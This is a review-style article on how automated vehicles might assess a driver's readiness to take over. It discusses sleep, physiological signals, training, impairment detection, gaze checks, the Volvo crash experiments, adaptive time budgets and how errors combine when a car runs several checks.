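In Gil and colleagues' car, the driver confirms a takeover by pressing on the wheel or the brake. An experiment on sleep gives some idea of how well such a confirmation indicates that the driver is ready. For *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to sleep for no more than four hours the night before, then had them nap in a simulated self-driving car. After 20, 40 or 60 minutes, the car raised the reclined seat, sounded a tone every five seconds and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. Participants took an average of 16.4 seconds to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

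*Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) reports how the same people drove after pressing the button. They made more driving errors when the request had woken them from stable or deep sleep than when they were already awake, but they did not take significantly longer to press the button.

A button press is better evidence of willingness than of capability, but this experiment can't show how much better. The participants had agreed to take over, and pressing the button presumably also silenced the alarm. Response speed isn't conclusive either. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers who understood the traffic situation better responded faster, particularly when the response was a reflex. Spare mental capacity had more influence on how well they took over.

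Pressing the button out of habit is dangerous mainly when the driver then returns to her game instead of driving. The car could guard against this by keeping control until she has also steered or braked in a way that fits the road.

A second button for declining would also help. In Gil and colleagues' design, refusing is treated the same as not responding, so the car has to wait for the time to run out. If the driver could decline, the car could start the fallback plan at once. However, some drivers might decline just to finish a film, and a Level 3 car might then stop on a motorway without good reason.

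### Trust, workload and signals from the body

In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether bodily signals relate to takeover performance directly or through what the driver thinks and feels. In a simulator, 42 drivers with no experience of driver-assistance systems each made 21 takeovers, with ten seconds' notice, at a motorway exit, an accident or a patch of fog. Before most takeovers, they did a mental task, such as counting backwards from 3,000 in threes.

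Sensors recorded the drivers' heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements for the two minutes before each takeover request. After each takeover, the drivers filled in questionnaires about their workload and their trust in the automation. Wang and colleagues scored the quality of each takeover by how gently the driver braked, how little the car's speed jumped and how little the car strayed sideways.

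They analysed 812 takeovers with a structural equation model, which fits several linked regressions at once and can include quantities, such as trust, that no single measurement captures. These are the main links it found:

| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Eye activity | Trust | 0.29 |
| Skin conductance | Trust | −0.12 |
| Eye activity | Workload | 0.08 |
| Heart-rate variability and related measures | Workload | −0.10 |
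| Depth and variability of breathing | Workload | 0.08 |
| Workload | Takeover time | 0.20 |
| Trust | Takeover time | 0.14 |
| Trust | Takeover quality | 0.08 |

The coefficients are standardised, so 0.20 means that a rise of one standard deviation in workload goes with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in takeover time. No bodily signal had a significant direct link to takeover time or quality. To get an indirect link, the model multiplies the coefficients along each route and adds the results. For eye activity and takeover time, this gives:

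(0.29 × 0.137) + (0.08 × 0.202) ≈ 0.056

This was the largest indirect link in the study. If takeover times had a standard deviation of two seconds, a large change in eye activity (one standard deviation) would go with a difference of about a tenth of a second in takeover time. That difference is far too small for a car to judge a particular driver by.

Drivers who trusted the automation more took over more slowly but more smoothly, so a car couldn't simply treat high trust as a good or bad sign of readiness. Wang and colleagues suggest that these drivers relied on the automation for longer and felt less stress when they took control. They deny the link between trust and takeover time in one sentence of their discussion, but report it in both their results and conclusion. Smoothness is also an imperfect measure of safety, because harder braking worsens the score even though drivers were supposed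 to slow down in the fog.

The model also can't establish what causes what. Wang and colleagues chose the direction of each link from earlier research, and the data might fit the reverse direction equally well. Drivers rated their trust after each takeover, so a smooth one may have made them more trusting, even though they were told to rate the period before it. The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for workload, because the experimenters varied the drivers' mental tasks. The study found no direct link from the bodily signals, but it may have been unable to detect a weak one. One of the six measures of fit, the comparative fit index, was 0.931, below the 0.95 that the paper lists as the minimum acceptable value.

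The study does not address refusal. The analysis left out 70 takeovers, all because sensor data were missing, so it seems that nobody declined to drive.

A car that took a stress signal such as a fast heartbeat as a sign of alertness would even rate some of its sleepiest drivers as the most awake. In the sleep experiment, Tomzig and colleagues found that drivers' heart rates in the first 30 seconds after the takeover were about 9.5 beats a minute higher if the request had woken them from stable or deep sleep than if they had been awake. Drivers with higher heart rates also reported feeling sleepier. The researchers think the cause may be the stress of having to act while still half asleep.

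### What a licence and training can show

A car can record that its driver has a licence, has driven for ten years or has completed a course on its automation, but these facts may reveal little about how the driver will handle a takeover.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, ran two experiments on driver-assistance training, each with 60 people. In the first, everyone learned what the systems do and where they fail. One group also got feedback on their answers to questions, and another learned about distraction and overtrust. The second experiment compared videos with lessons in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. Every type of training improved people's knowledge, but in a simulator afterwards, none made them significantly better at deciding to switch the systems off where they would not work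 reliably. Designing a car to accept a completed course as proof of capability would therefore mean assuming that drivers who know more also make better decisions, which these experiments did not show.

Training aimed at the takeover itself has had more effect. In a 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues divided 48 novice drivers into three equal groups. The first learned only how to operate the automation. The second also had lessons on the automation's limits, distraction and the driver's responsibilities. The third had these lessons and then practised four takeovers with feedback. Each driver later made four takeovers in a simulator, with six or ten seconds' notice.

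Both of the other groups reacted more than 0.8 seconds faster than the first group, a useful gain when there are only six seconds. The drivers who had practised also stayed, on average, about 11 cm closer to the centre of the lane than the first group. However, they reacted no faster than the drivers who had only had the extra lessons, and their lane keeping was not significantly better.

Drivers who had practised may have been quicker partly because they were less absorbed in the screen tasks before the request, rather than because they were more skilled. They spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the first group, and they completed fewer tasks. Trust did not differ between the groups. The experiment tested people shortly after training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

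Some lasting abilities do not appear in any driving record. Of the abilities tested in *Highly automated driving*, a study published in December 2025, working memory mattered most for avoiding a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Working memory is the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. A driver uses it to remember a car seen in the mirror while looking at the road ahead. A manufacturer could test it when somebody buys a car, but few buyers would welcome the test, and a good score would not mean that a driver who had just woken up was ready to take over.

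### Sleepiness and the minutes after waking

Automation can reduce a driver's capability during a journey. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people supervising a self-driving car with people driving by hand, all on their usual sleep schedules. The supervisors felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often and reacted more slowly. A driver who was alert when she set off may therefore be much less alert an hour later.

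*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, recommends that a Level 3 drive with nothing else to do last no more than 15 minutes, because people get tired. This complicates the case against other activities, since a game might keep a driver awake while also absorbing her attention. UDV adds that technical systems cannot assess a driver's condition with certainty, but that even tired drivers manage takeovers about as well as people driving without automation if they have enough warning.

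Waking up causes a more severe but temporary problem called sleep inertia, a slowed and confused state. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, 31 drivers took over in a simulator 15 seconds after waking from stable sleep, and made more errors than when they were alert. Their lane keeping was much worse for the first three minutes, and they held their speed less steadily for at least ten minutes.

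People need much longer to take over after a nap if nobody hurries them. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) recorded 33 simulator drives by nine people who could take control when they felt ready. They took one and a half minutes on average, and about three and a half at most. The 16 seconds in Tomzig and colleagues' experiment may therefore reflect the 30-second limit more than the drivers' readiness.

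Tomzig and colleagues found that the kind of sleep drivers had during a nap predicted their driving errors, but the length of the nap did not. Limiting the length of naps may therefore not prevent these errors, although aviation limits pilots' planned naps to 40 minutes to avoid deep sleep. Tomzig and colleagues want driver monitoring systems to track sleep stages, which they measured with electrodes on the scalp. A camera can detect closed eyes, but using one to tell light sleep from deep sleep would be much harder.

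A more practical rule is to record when the driver woke up and wait before handing over control. For a planned takeover, the car could wake her at least three minutes beforehand, and preferably ten. But the recovery times come from people who were already driving, and someone who sits still after the alarm might recover more slowly or go back to sleep.

### Can a car detect that its driver is drunk?

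Alcohol affects takeovers at a level many drivers would recognise as the legal limit. In a simulator experiment, 36 drivers took over after a placebo or with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% or 0.08%. At 0.08%, they took longer to start driving again and controlled speed and steering less well. At 0.05%, fewer measures got worse, and the differences were not statistically significant.

A 2021 US law directed NHTSA to write a standard requiring all new cars to have technology that detects and prevents impaired driving. The deadline of 15 November 2024 passed without a final rule, as two members of Congress complained in a letter to the agency (Dingell and Lujan, 2025).

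NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains the delay. The agency reviewed breath sensors, touch sensors that detect alcohol, cameras, and software that looks for erratic steering, according to Carscoops' *Federally Mandated Driver Surveillance Tech Faces Delay After New Findings*. None met the legal requirement to work accurately without any action by the driver. The Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide If You’re Too Impaired* quotes the agency as saying it knows of no technology that claims to come "anywhere close" to the accuracy needed.

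High accuracy matters because most drivers are sober. Suppose, for illustration, that one journey in 100 has a drunk driver, and a detector is right 99% of the time about drunk and sober drivers alike. In 10,000 journeys, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 drunk drivers, but it would also flag 99 of the 9,900 sober ones, so half of its alarms would be false. If drunk driving were rarer, the same detector would have an even larger share of false alarms.

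While a car steers itself, software that monitors for erratic steering can't detect whether the driver is fit to take over, and neither can Ford's drowsiness feature. A breath test before the trip would miss a driver who starts drinking once the automation is on, which she may think is safe.

In its 2024 notice about the planned rule, NHTSA also listed the difficulty of telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart, and it left out other drugs because the technology was too immature. In a takeover, the car's response should depend on which of these is affecting the driver. A distracted driver may need only a prompt and a sleepy one may need several minutes, but if the driver is drunk, the car needs to keep control and stop. Illness is harder still to identify, since a migraine and a stroke might both first make a driver slow to respond.

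### Unequal errors and stored data

In the structural equation study, Wang and colleagues found that differences between individuals affected every signal they measured, skin conductance most. A single stress threshold would therefore pass some drivers too easily and reject others who were calm. This is evidence that people differ, but it does not establish that any detector on sale works less well for a particular group.

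Using age as a shortcut would also treat people unfairly. In a 2022 review by Gasne and colleagues, only five of 14 studies reported poorer takeovers among older adults. A car that assumed every older driver was less capable would be wrong about many of them. Older drivers may also be more willing to take over. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* found that drivers' confidence about taking over in risky situations increased with age.

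The system that Mostafavi and colleagues are developing could treat drivers unequally without anyone intending it. It would set a driver's time budget from earlier takeovers by people similar in age, gender, personality and trust in automation, among other things. If it found no similar case, it would allow four seconds. Mostafavi and colleagues call this default conservative, but they also report that measured takeover times range from about two seconds to more than 40. Drivers unlike anyone in the database could therefore get too little time.

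The same design would need a lasting record of each driver's personality and past performance. FreightWaves' *Will NHTSA’s Anti-Drunk-Driving Tech Mandate Survive 2025?* lists privacy, surveillance, false alarms and liability among the objections to impairment detection in the United States. Records of heart rhythm, sleep or alcohol would be more sensitive than a record of who sat in which seat, because they could reveal an illness or addiction to an insurer or employer.

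A system that checks only whether the driver is ready now could delete its measurements after each takeover. Comparing her heart rate with her own normal rate, rather than an average driver's, would be fairer but would require keeping some health data. Storing that baseline only in the car, and letting her erase it, would avoid giving the manufacturer her medical history.

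## Do people who pass the checks take over safely?

A readiness check is useful only if the drivers who pass it go on to drive better than those who fail it. To find out, researchers have to compare the check's result with the driving that follows, which they score in different ways. Some record how soon the driver acts and others how well she then controls the car, and a driver can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

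### How soon the driver acts

Takeover time starts at the takeover request, but researchers disagree about when it ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready to steer. Others measure until the driver makes a deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

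Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another. Reaching for the wheel when the alarm sounds is largely a reflex, and drivers do it whether the road ahead is empty or blocked by an accident. Deciding what to do takes longer, so a driver's hands can be on the wheel well before she understands the traffic.

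The 2° threshold doesn't fully solve this problem, because it measures only how far the wheel has turned. A startled driver who jerks the wheel meets it as easily as one who has checked her mirrors and started to change lane.

An earlier meta-analysis of takeover times by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) covered 520 cases from the literature, according to Liang and colleagues. The mean takeover times in these cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. People with longer time budgets generally took longer to take over but then drove better, so a slow takeover is not necessarily bad.

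A car that allowed only for the average takeover time would also give the slowest drivers too little time. Most people take over fairly quickly, but a minority need much longer.

Traffic also affects how quickly people take over. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. A check of the driver alone would have missed the effect of traffic, which was the larger of the two.

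### How well the driver then controls the car

Takeover quality is harder to define. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover performance and found no agreed standard. These are some of the common ones:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something | Sudden, hard braking can improve it |
| Maximum deceleration | How hard the driver braked | Hard braking may have been necessary |
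| Maximum sideways acceleration | How sharply the driver swerved | A sharp swerve may have prevented a crash |
| Variation in lane position | How steadily the driver steered | A sensible lane change increases it |
| The driver's own rating | Effort, stress or comfort | She may not know how close she came to crashing |

Time to collision is the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed or direction:

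time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

A car approaching a stopped lorry at 20 metres a second has three seconds left before a collision when it is 60 metres away. The minimum is the lowest value this time reaches during the takeover.

These measures can conflict, so the choice between them affects what researchers recommend. Liang and colleagues suspect this is one reason studies with similar takeover times suggest different time budgets, since some aim for safety and others for efficiency. It makes sense to judge a readiness check first by counting collisions and near misses, and to consider comfort only among safe takeovers.

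Researchers also need to measure takeover quality for long enough. In the simulator study that Morgan and colleagues cite, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, and by any definition of takeover time they had finished taking over before then.

### Crashing with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers who look ready will act when they need to. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. On a test track in Sweden, each person supervised a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

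In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road, and the test car braked by itself. Only six of them steered away from the obstacle, and one was asleep.

In the other two experiments, the test car neither braked nor warned the driver. The 16 people in the second experiment received written instructions about the car's limitations. The 60 people in the third had half an hour of training, including a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. Everybody got reminders after looking away for too long, and half the people in the third experiment also got reminders to hold the wheel.

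| Experiment | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Third | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Third | Eyes | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Third | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Third | Eyes and hands | Car | 15 | 5 |

21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Nine were in the group that had to hold the wheel, and seven of those nine had their hands on it before the crash.

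Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. The car had driven well for half an hour, and many drivers expected it to handle the obstacle too. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed also rated their trust in the car higher, at 6.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8 for the rest. The researchers conclude that the missing element was "understanding the need for action", which neither a camera nor a wheel sensor can detect directly.

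Only 76 drivers took part, so the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. A rule requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no significant difference in the third experiment, where nine of 30 drivers crashed with the rule and seven of 30 without it. But these groups were so small that the rule could still reduce the crash rate by about 15 percentage points.

### From noticing to steering

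In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers, so their study can't confirm the crash rate, but it shows how the crashes happened. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the car in front, and reappeared when that car swerved.

In the third experiment, drivers typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before they reached the obstacle, but began to steer only about one and a half seconds before it. So they often noticed that something was wrong about six seconds before they acted. Drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others. A third of those who crashed did not touch the wheel before impact, and none of them braked.

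All 21 crashes happened to the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car. None of the other 30 drivers crashed. This is weaker evidence that trust caused the crashes than it looks, because the drivers rated their trust after the event. Somebody who has just hit a rubbish bag without steering may explain her inaction by saying that she trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the crash may have influenced the answers, and treat the link as an association rather than a cause.

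They also limit their conclusion about hands to this kind of obstacle. Holding the wheel might help more if the automation suddenly steered the wrong way, because the driver could resist by reflex. They cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers coped better when the car had made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look up.

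Simulator studies also find that looking is not enough for a safe takeover. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people supervising automation began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and came closer to a collision, than people driving by hand. The study also found an isolated difference in how soon people first looked at a possible hazard, but the researchers suspect it was a false positive.

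Louw (2016) describes an experiment that disengaged groups of drivers from the road in different ways, such as giving them a visual task. When the drivers had to attend to the road again, the groups first looked in different places, but these differences disappeared within a second and the groups crashed at similar rates. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event had moved their eyes erratically as they approached it, while the others had looked ahead more steadily. A readiness check could test whether a driver's gaze is steady as well as on the road, although researchers would first have to show that steadiness predicts crashes among drivers outside this experiment.

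### Would a readiness check have caught these drivers?

Victor and colleagues' third experiment allows a rough test. They report what share of the drivers looked away from the road in the five seconds before the obstacle. Converting those percentages back into numbers of people gives:

| Last five seconds | Drivers | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept looking at the road | 51 | 10 | 20% |
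| Looked away at least once | 9 | 6 | 67% |

An attention check that required five unbroken seconds of watching the road would have been informative, since the drivers who failed it crashed more than three times as often as those who passed. But it would have passed 10 of the 16 drivers who crashed. A two-second check would have been almost useless, because all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. These figures probably overstate how well the five-second check would work, since it is easier to find a rule that fits past crashes than one that predicts new ones.

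A longer record of where drivers look might work better. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, Tivesten and colleagues (2019) examined where the same drivers had looked during the half hour before the obstacle appeared. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road, and slow responses to the reminders were also associated with a higher risk of crashing. A car could keep this record for a supervising driver, but at Level 3 it would mostly show that the driver had looked away, which Level 3 allows.

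The other conditions would have caught even fewer people. Everybody was in the driver's seat and drove regularly. The drivers who crashed were not obviously unwilling to steer, and many probably would have steered if they had known that the car would not. They lacked a correct belief about who was going to act, and none of the three conditions clearly covers that.

However, these drivers never received a takeover request. A driver who has just confirmed a takeover, as Gil and colleagues' design requires, has much less reason to expect the car to steer around an obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a prompt would have made the drivers respond earlier, but did not test this.

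The Volvo experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on hand and gaze checks alone at Level 2, or whenever automation may fail without warning. They are less informative about a check that leads to an explicit takeover request at Level 3.

A clear request to take over may improve the timing of a person's response more than its quality. Morgan and colleagues describe a simulator study by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which 40 people either drove by hand or took over after an audible warning. The people taking over began to brake immediately after the warning, but they braked less effectively than those driving by hand. Merat and Jamson attributed this mainly to a poorer understanding of the situation. Drivers' expectations may also have mattered, because the automation handled some hazards itself and drivers could not be sure when they would have to act.

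### Fixed time budgets

Asking drivers to take over sooner would give them more time to understand the traffic. Experiments most often give them seven seconds, a time budget that goes back to a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. But Gold and colleagues found that drivers had poor awareness of the situation with that budget. The recommended budgets in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare range from five to 15 seconds.

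Liang and colleagues call the part of the budget left after the driver's first deliberate input the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The buffer covers the intervention time, in which the driver deals with whatever caused the request, and any remaining action time. If it is negative, the car reaches its limit before the driver has done anything deliberate.

A longer budget lengthens the buffer by less than the time added, because some drivers use part of the extra time to prepare. When Gold and colleagues increased the budget from five seconds to seven, the average takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so the buffer grew by only about 1.2 seconds. Takeover times seem to stop rising once the budget is long enough. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second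 budget, but was only 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget.

Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended. The remaining buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. They think this suggests that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

This only weakly supports a general rule. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so the recommendations partly reflect where the researchers stopped testing. One study with a 15-second budget also raises the average buffer considerably; without it, the average would be about 5.3 seconds.

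There is less agreement about whether a time budget can be too long. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeover performance improves as the budget grows, then declines gently and levels off. Their measure of performance includes the driver's experience, and they expect very long budgets to remain safe. One danger is that a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. But older participants in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15. For a planned takeover at a city boundary, the extra time seems worth a slightly irritating early request.

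### Adapting the budget to the driver

An adaptive system estimates how long the driver will need and times the request accordingly:

time budget = predicted takeover time + chosen takeover buffer

Suppose two cars are travelling at 120 km/h. One driver is watching the road and the other is reading. The predicted takeover times below are invented, but the four-second buffer comes from an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), who compared buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that met their collision target.

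| | Driver watching the road | Driver reading |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeover time | 2.5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Buffer with a fixed seven-second budget | 4.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Adaptive budget with a four-second buffer | 6.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Distance covered during the adaptive budget | 217 metres | 333 metres |

The fixed budget suits the first driver but leaves the second driver one second to brake or change lane. The adaptive budget gives both drivers the same buffer if the prediction is right. But if the second driver actually needs nine seconds, her buffer shrinks to one second again.

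The last row shows that the car must identify a problem 333 metres ahead to give the reader the adaptive budget of ten seconds, compared with 233 metres for a seven-second budget. That is easy for a city boundary on a map but may be impossible for an object in the road. If the car detects an obstacle only 200 metres away, it can't give either driver enough time, so it must slow down, which lengthens the time available, or start its fallback plan.

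Gil and colleagues use the readiness check to decide whether to transfer control, while an adaptive system uses the driver's state to decide when to start asking her to take over. The two approaches work well together, since the car could make its request earlier if the driver is reading and still keep control until she has looked up.

### Has anyone tested a request that depends on readiness?

Li, Hou and colleagues (2021) adjusted the time budget to how visually distracted the driver was and how many takeovers she had already made. A later version also accounted for fatigue and traffic. Liang and colleagues object that Li and Hou's group calculated the buffer after the takeovers, from how well each had gone, whereas a car on the road must set it beforehand.

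Mostafavi and colleagues cite more recent work by Lu and colleagues (2025), the developers of the sensor gloves, as showing that fixed budgets cannot cope with how much real takeovers vary. Their own design reuses the time budget from whichever similar past takeover went best. If the new takeover then goes badly by any of several measures, the car corrects the stored budget:

revised budget = budget used + (observed takeover time − takeover time in the earlier case)

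This rule can reduce the time allowed for future takeovers after a driver takes over badly. Suppose the car allows a driver seven seconds because a similar driver took four seconds and drove well. The new driver panics, grabs the wheel after three seconds and brakes too hard. The revised budget is 7 + (3 − 4) = 6 seconds, because the rule treats a short takeover time as a sign that the driver needed less time, when she may have hurried. Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating their design in simulations and experiments, so they may yet correct this.

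None of this work tests the full check of opportunity, willingness and capability. Neither Li, Hou and colleagues nor Mostafavi and colleagues required the car to confirm that the driver was in the right seat, willing to drive and sober. Gil and colleagues' 28 tests did not measure how safely real drivers then drove. So it is still unproven that a full check makes takeovers safer than a well-timed request alone.

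A fair experiment would randomly assign drivers to a fixed takeover request or to one that depends on the check. It would also have to count every approach to the limit of the automation, including those where the car kept control and stopped. Otherwise the check could look successful just because it excluded the worst drivers. If it prevented five bad takeovers but caused ten unnecessary stops in motorway traffic, the results for completed takeovers would improve even though the road became more dangerous.

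### Simulators, test tracks and real roads

Most of what researchers know about takeovers comes from driving simulators, where they can repeat a hazard exactly and nobody gets hurt. But the participants know something is likely to happen. Morgan and colleagues found that studies often used experienced, high-mileage drivers, many of whom had been in a simulator before, and that people usually practised with the automation first. The drive typically included one takeover, near the end.

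Unlike a participant in a simulator study, an owner might use the automation for weeks without an unexpected takeover request, then get one while absorbed in a film. Kosovicheva and colleagues found, using video clips, that people are worse at noticing hazards when hazards are rare, so simulator studies may well overestimate how ready drivers will be. Repeated takeovers add to the problem by giving participants practice. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' structural equation study each made 21, probably more than many owners would make in months.

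Simulators could also make drivers look worse than they are, because a crash has no consequences. The Volvo experiments used a real car, but the same doubt applies. There was no other traffic, researchers sat in the car, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. On a public road, fear might have made them steer sooner. But participants had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, and an owner whose car has driven well for a year may trust it more.

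Data from real roads do not settle the question. Liang and colleagues compare the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi collected in 2019. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained staff watching for faults, so their times are a poor guide to how long somebody reading a book would need. Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the drivers performed afterwards.

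Serious failures are hard to study because an adequate check would make them rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 ends in a crash, researchers would need about 3,000 takeovers without a crash. An experiment with 30 drivers in each group can detect large differences in braking or steering, but only cars in everyday use will produce enough takeovers to measure the crash rate. Carmakers would have to record the result of each check and the minute of driving that followed, including cases in which the driver failed the check and the car had to stop.

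## Should readiness be a yes-or-no condition or a probability?

Gil and colleagues' takeover precondition is either true or false, so a driver who barely meets it gets control just like one who meets it easily. A probability would preserve that difference. But if the car combined everything into one score, a driver's alertness might make up for her being in the wrong seat. Cámara and colleagues avoid this in their model of a renewable-energy plant by treating opportunity as yes or no, and willingness and capability as probabilities.

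### The operator at the energy plant

The plant's system has to add a computer, called a processor node, when new devices join the network and every existing node is full. If the system activates the node automatically, it can process 80 more data requests a second, compared with 150 more at the same running cost if an operator sets up the node by hand. The operator's node adds more because a person can also move existing devices between nodes, whereas the automatic method can attach only new ones.

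The system allows the operator 50 seconds to succeed, compared with 10 for the automatic method. If the operator fails, the system activates a node itself.

The system can text an operator only if one is on site and not busy. Once both are true, the model calculates:

chance of success = willingness × capability

Willingness depends on stress, on a scale from 0 to 10:

willingness = (10 − stress) ÷ 10

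Capability depends on training, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 if training is above 0.8, equal to the training level from 0.4 to 0.8, and a third of the training level below 0.4.

| Operator | Stress | Training | Willingness | Capability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained and fairly calm | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Partly trained and stressed | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
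| Poorly trained and completely calm | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The model multiplies the two numbers, so a high score in one cannot make up for a very low score in the other. Two middling scores also produce a poor result, as the example of the partly trained operator shows.

Cámara and colleagues assumed these functions rather than measuring them, and left experiments with real operators to future work. In the capability function, raising an operator's training from 0.39 to 0.40 implausibly triples their capability, from 0.13 to 0.40. The willingness function implies that an operator at maximum stress never completes the job, although some people surely would.

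### When should the system ask the operator?

Cámara and colleagues treat this decision as a stochastic multiplayer game, in which players take turns and chance affects the results of their moves. The system and its operator form one player, and the environment is the other. Here the environment only moves the clock forward, although in other games of this kind it can work against the system. The game is therefore a way to calculate the system's best expected score when the operator may not succeed.

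At every step, the system earns points for processing data quickly and for running few nodes, with 80% of the weight on speed. The program PRISM-games then calculates the system's highest expected total over 200 units of time. Cámara and colleagues ran it for many combinations of stress and training, which they call states.

The automatic strategy always scores 112.75, because the operator's condition does not affect it. The human strategy scores more than 140 with a fully trained, unstressed operator. Over all the states, it averages 114.66 and scores higher than the automatic one in about 45% of them. A system that always picked the better strategy for the current state would average 118.17.

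Cámara and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.93 points, which they describe as 7.94% over the automatic strategy and 7.81% over the human one. However, a footnote defines this figure as the gap between the better strategy and the worse one in each state. Nobody would run a plant by choosing the worse strategy every time. The averages imply smaller gains:

gain over automation alone = 118.17 − 112.75 = 5.42

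gain over the human strategy alone = 118.17 − 114.66 = 3.51

These are improvements of about 4.8% and 3.1%. In absolute terms they add up to 8.93, because in any state the better strategy gains the full difference between the two strategies when compared with the other one, and nothing when compared with itself.

The 45% figure weights every combination of stress and training equally, including those with almost no training, though a plant would be unlikely to employ such operators. A plant with well-trained staff would want to use them more than 45% of the time.

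In the model, even a low chance of success can justify choosing the operator. The system never picks operators whose training is below 0.4. Even with no stress, they have at most a 0.13 chance of success. It does pick some operators at stress level 8, whose chance is at most 0.20. The break-even point must therefore lie between 0.13 and 0.20, so the system should text the partly trained operator in the table, even though that operator will fail seven times out of ten. A low chance is enough at the plant because a failure causes less than a minute's delay before the automation does the job instead. Takeovers in a car need a much higher chance of success, because a failed one can end in a crash.

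The follow-up chapter *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues, 2016) adds experiments in which the outcome also depends on business priorities and on how people take part. The original game assumes that the operator and the system have the same goal. Cámara and colleagues planned to make the operator a separate player, since people may have their own reasons to go against policy. That version would better fit a driver who wants to finish a film.

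### How small errors combine

A yes-or-no check that requires several conditions turns away more ready people than any of its parts does. Suppose a car has separate checks for location, hands and attention, and each one correctly passes 95% of ready drivers. If their errors are independent, the share of ready drivers who pass all three is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

The car would refuse to hand control to about one ready driver in seven, and adding a fourth check of the same quality would raise that to nearly one in five.

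Errors may not be independent, particularly if two of the checks use the same camera, since dark glasses or bad light could disrupt both. The combined pass rate for three checks could then range from 85%, if they always fail for different drivers, to 95%, if they all fail for the same drivers. Overlapping errors raise the overall pass rate but are less fair, because the checks repeatedly turn away the same few people.

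The extra checks do little to catch a driver who is unready in only one way. Suppose the attention check misses 10% of drivers who are in their seats and holding the wheel but not paying attention. About 9% of these drivers would still pass all three checks, compared with 10% for the attention check alone.

If errors on the two attempts were independent, letting drivers who fail repeat the whole check would raise the pass rate for ready drivers from 86% to 98%. It would also raise the inattentive driver's pass rate from 9% to 17%. If the error came from something lasting, such as a ready driver's glasses, a second attempt would not help her.

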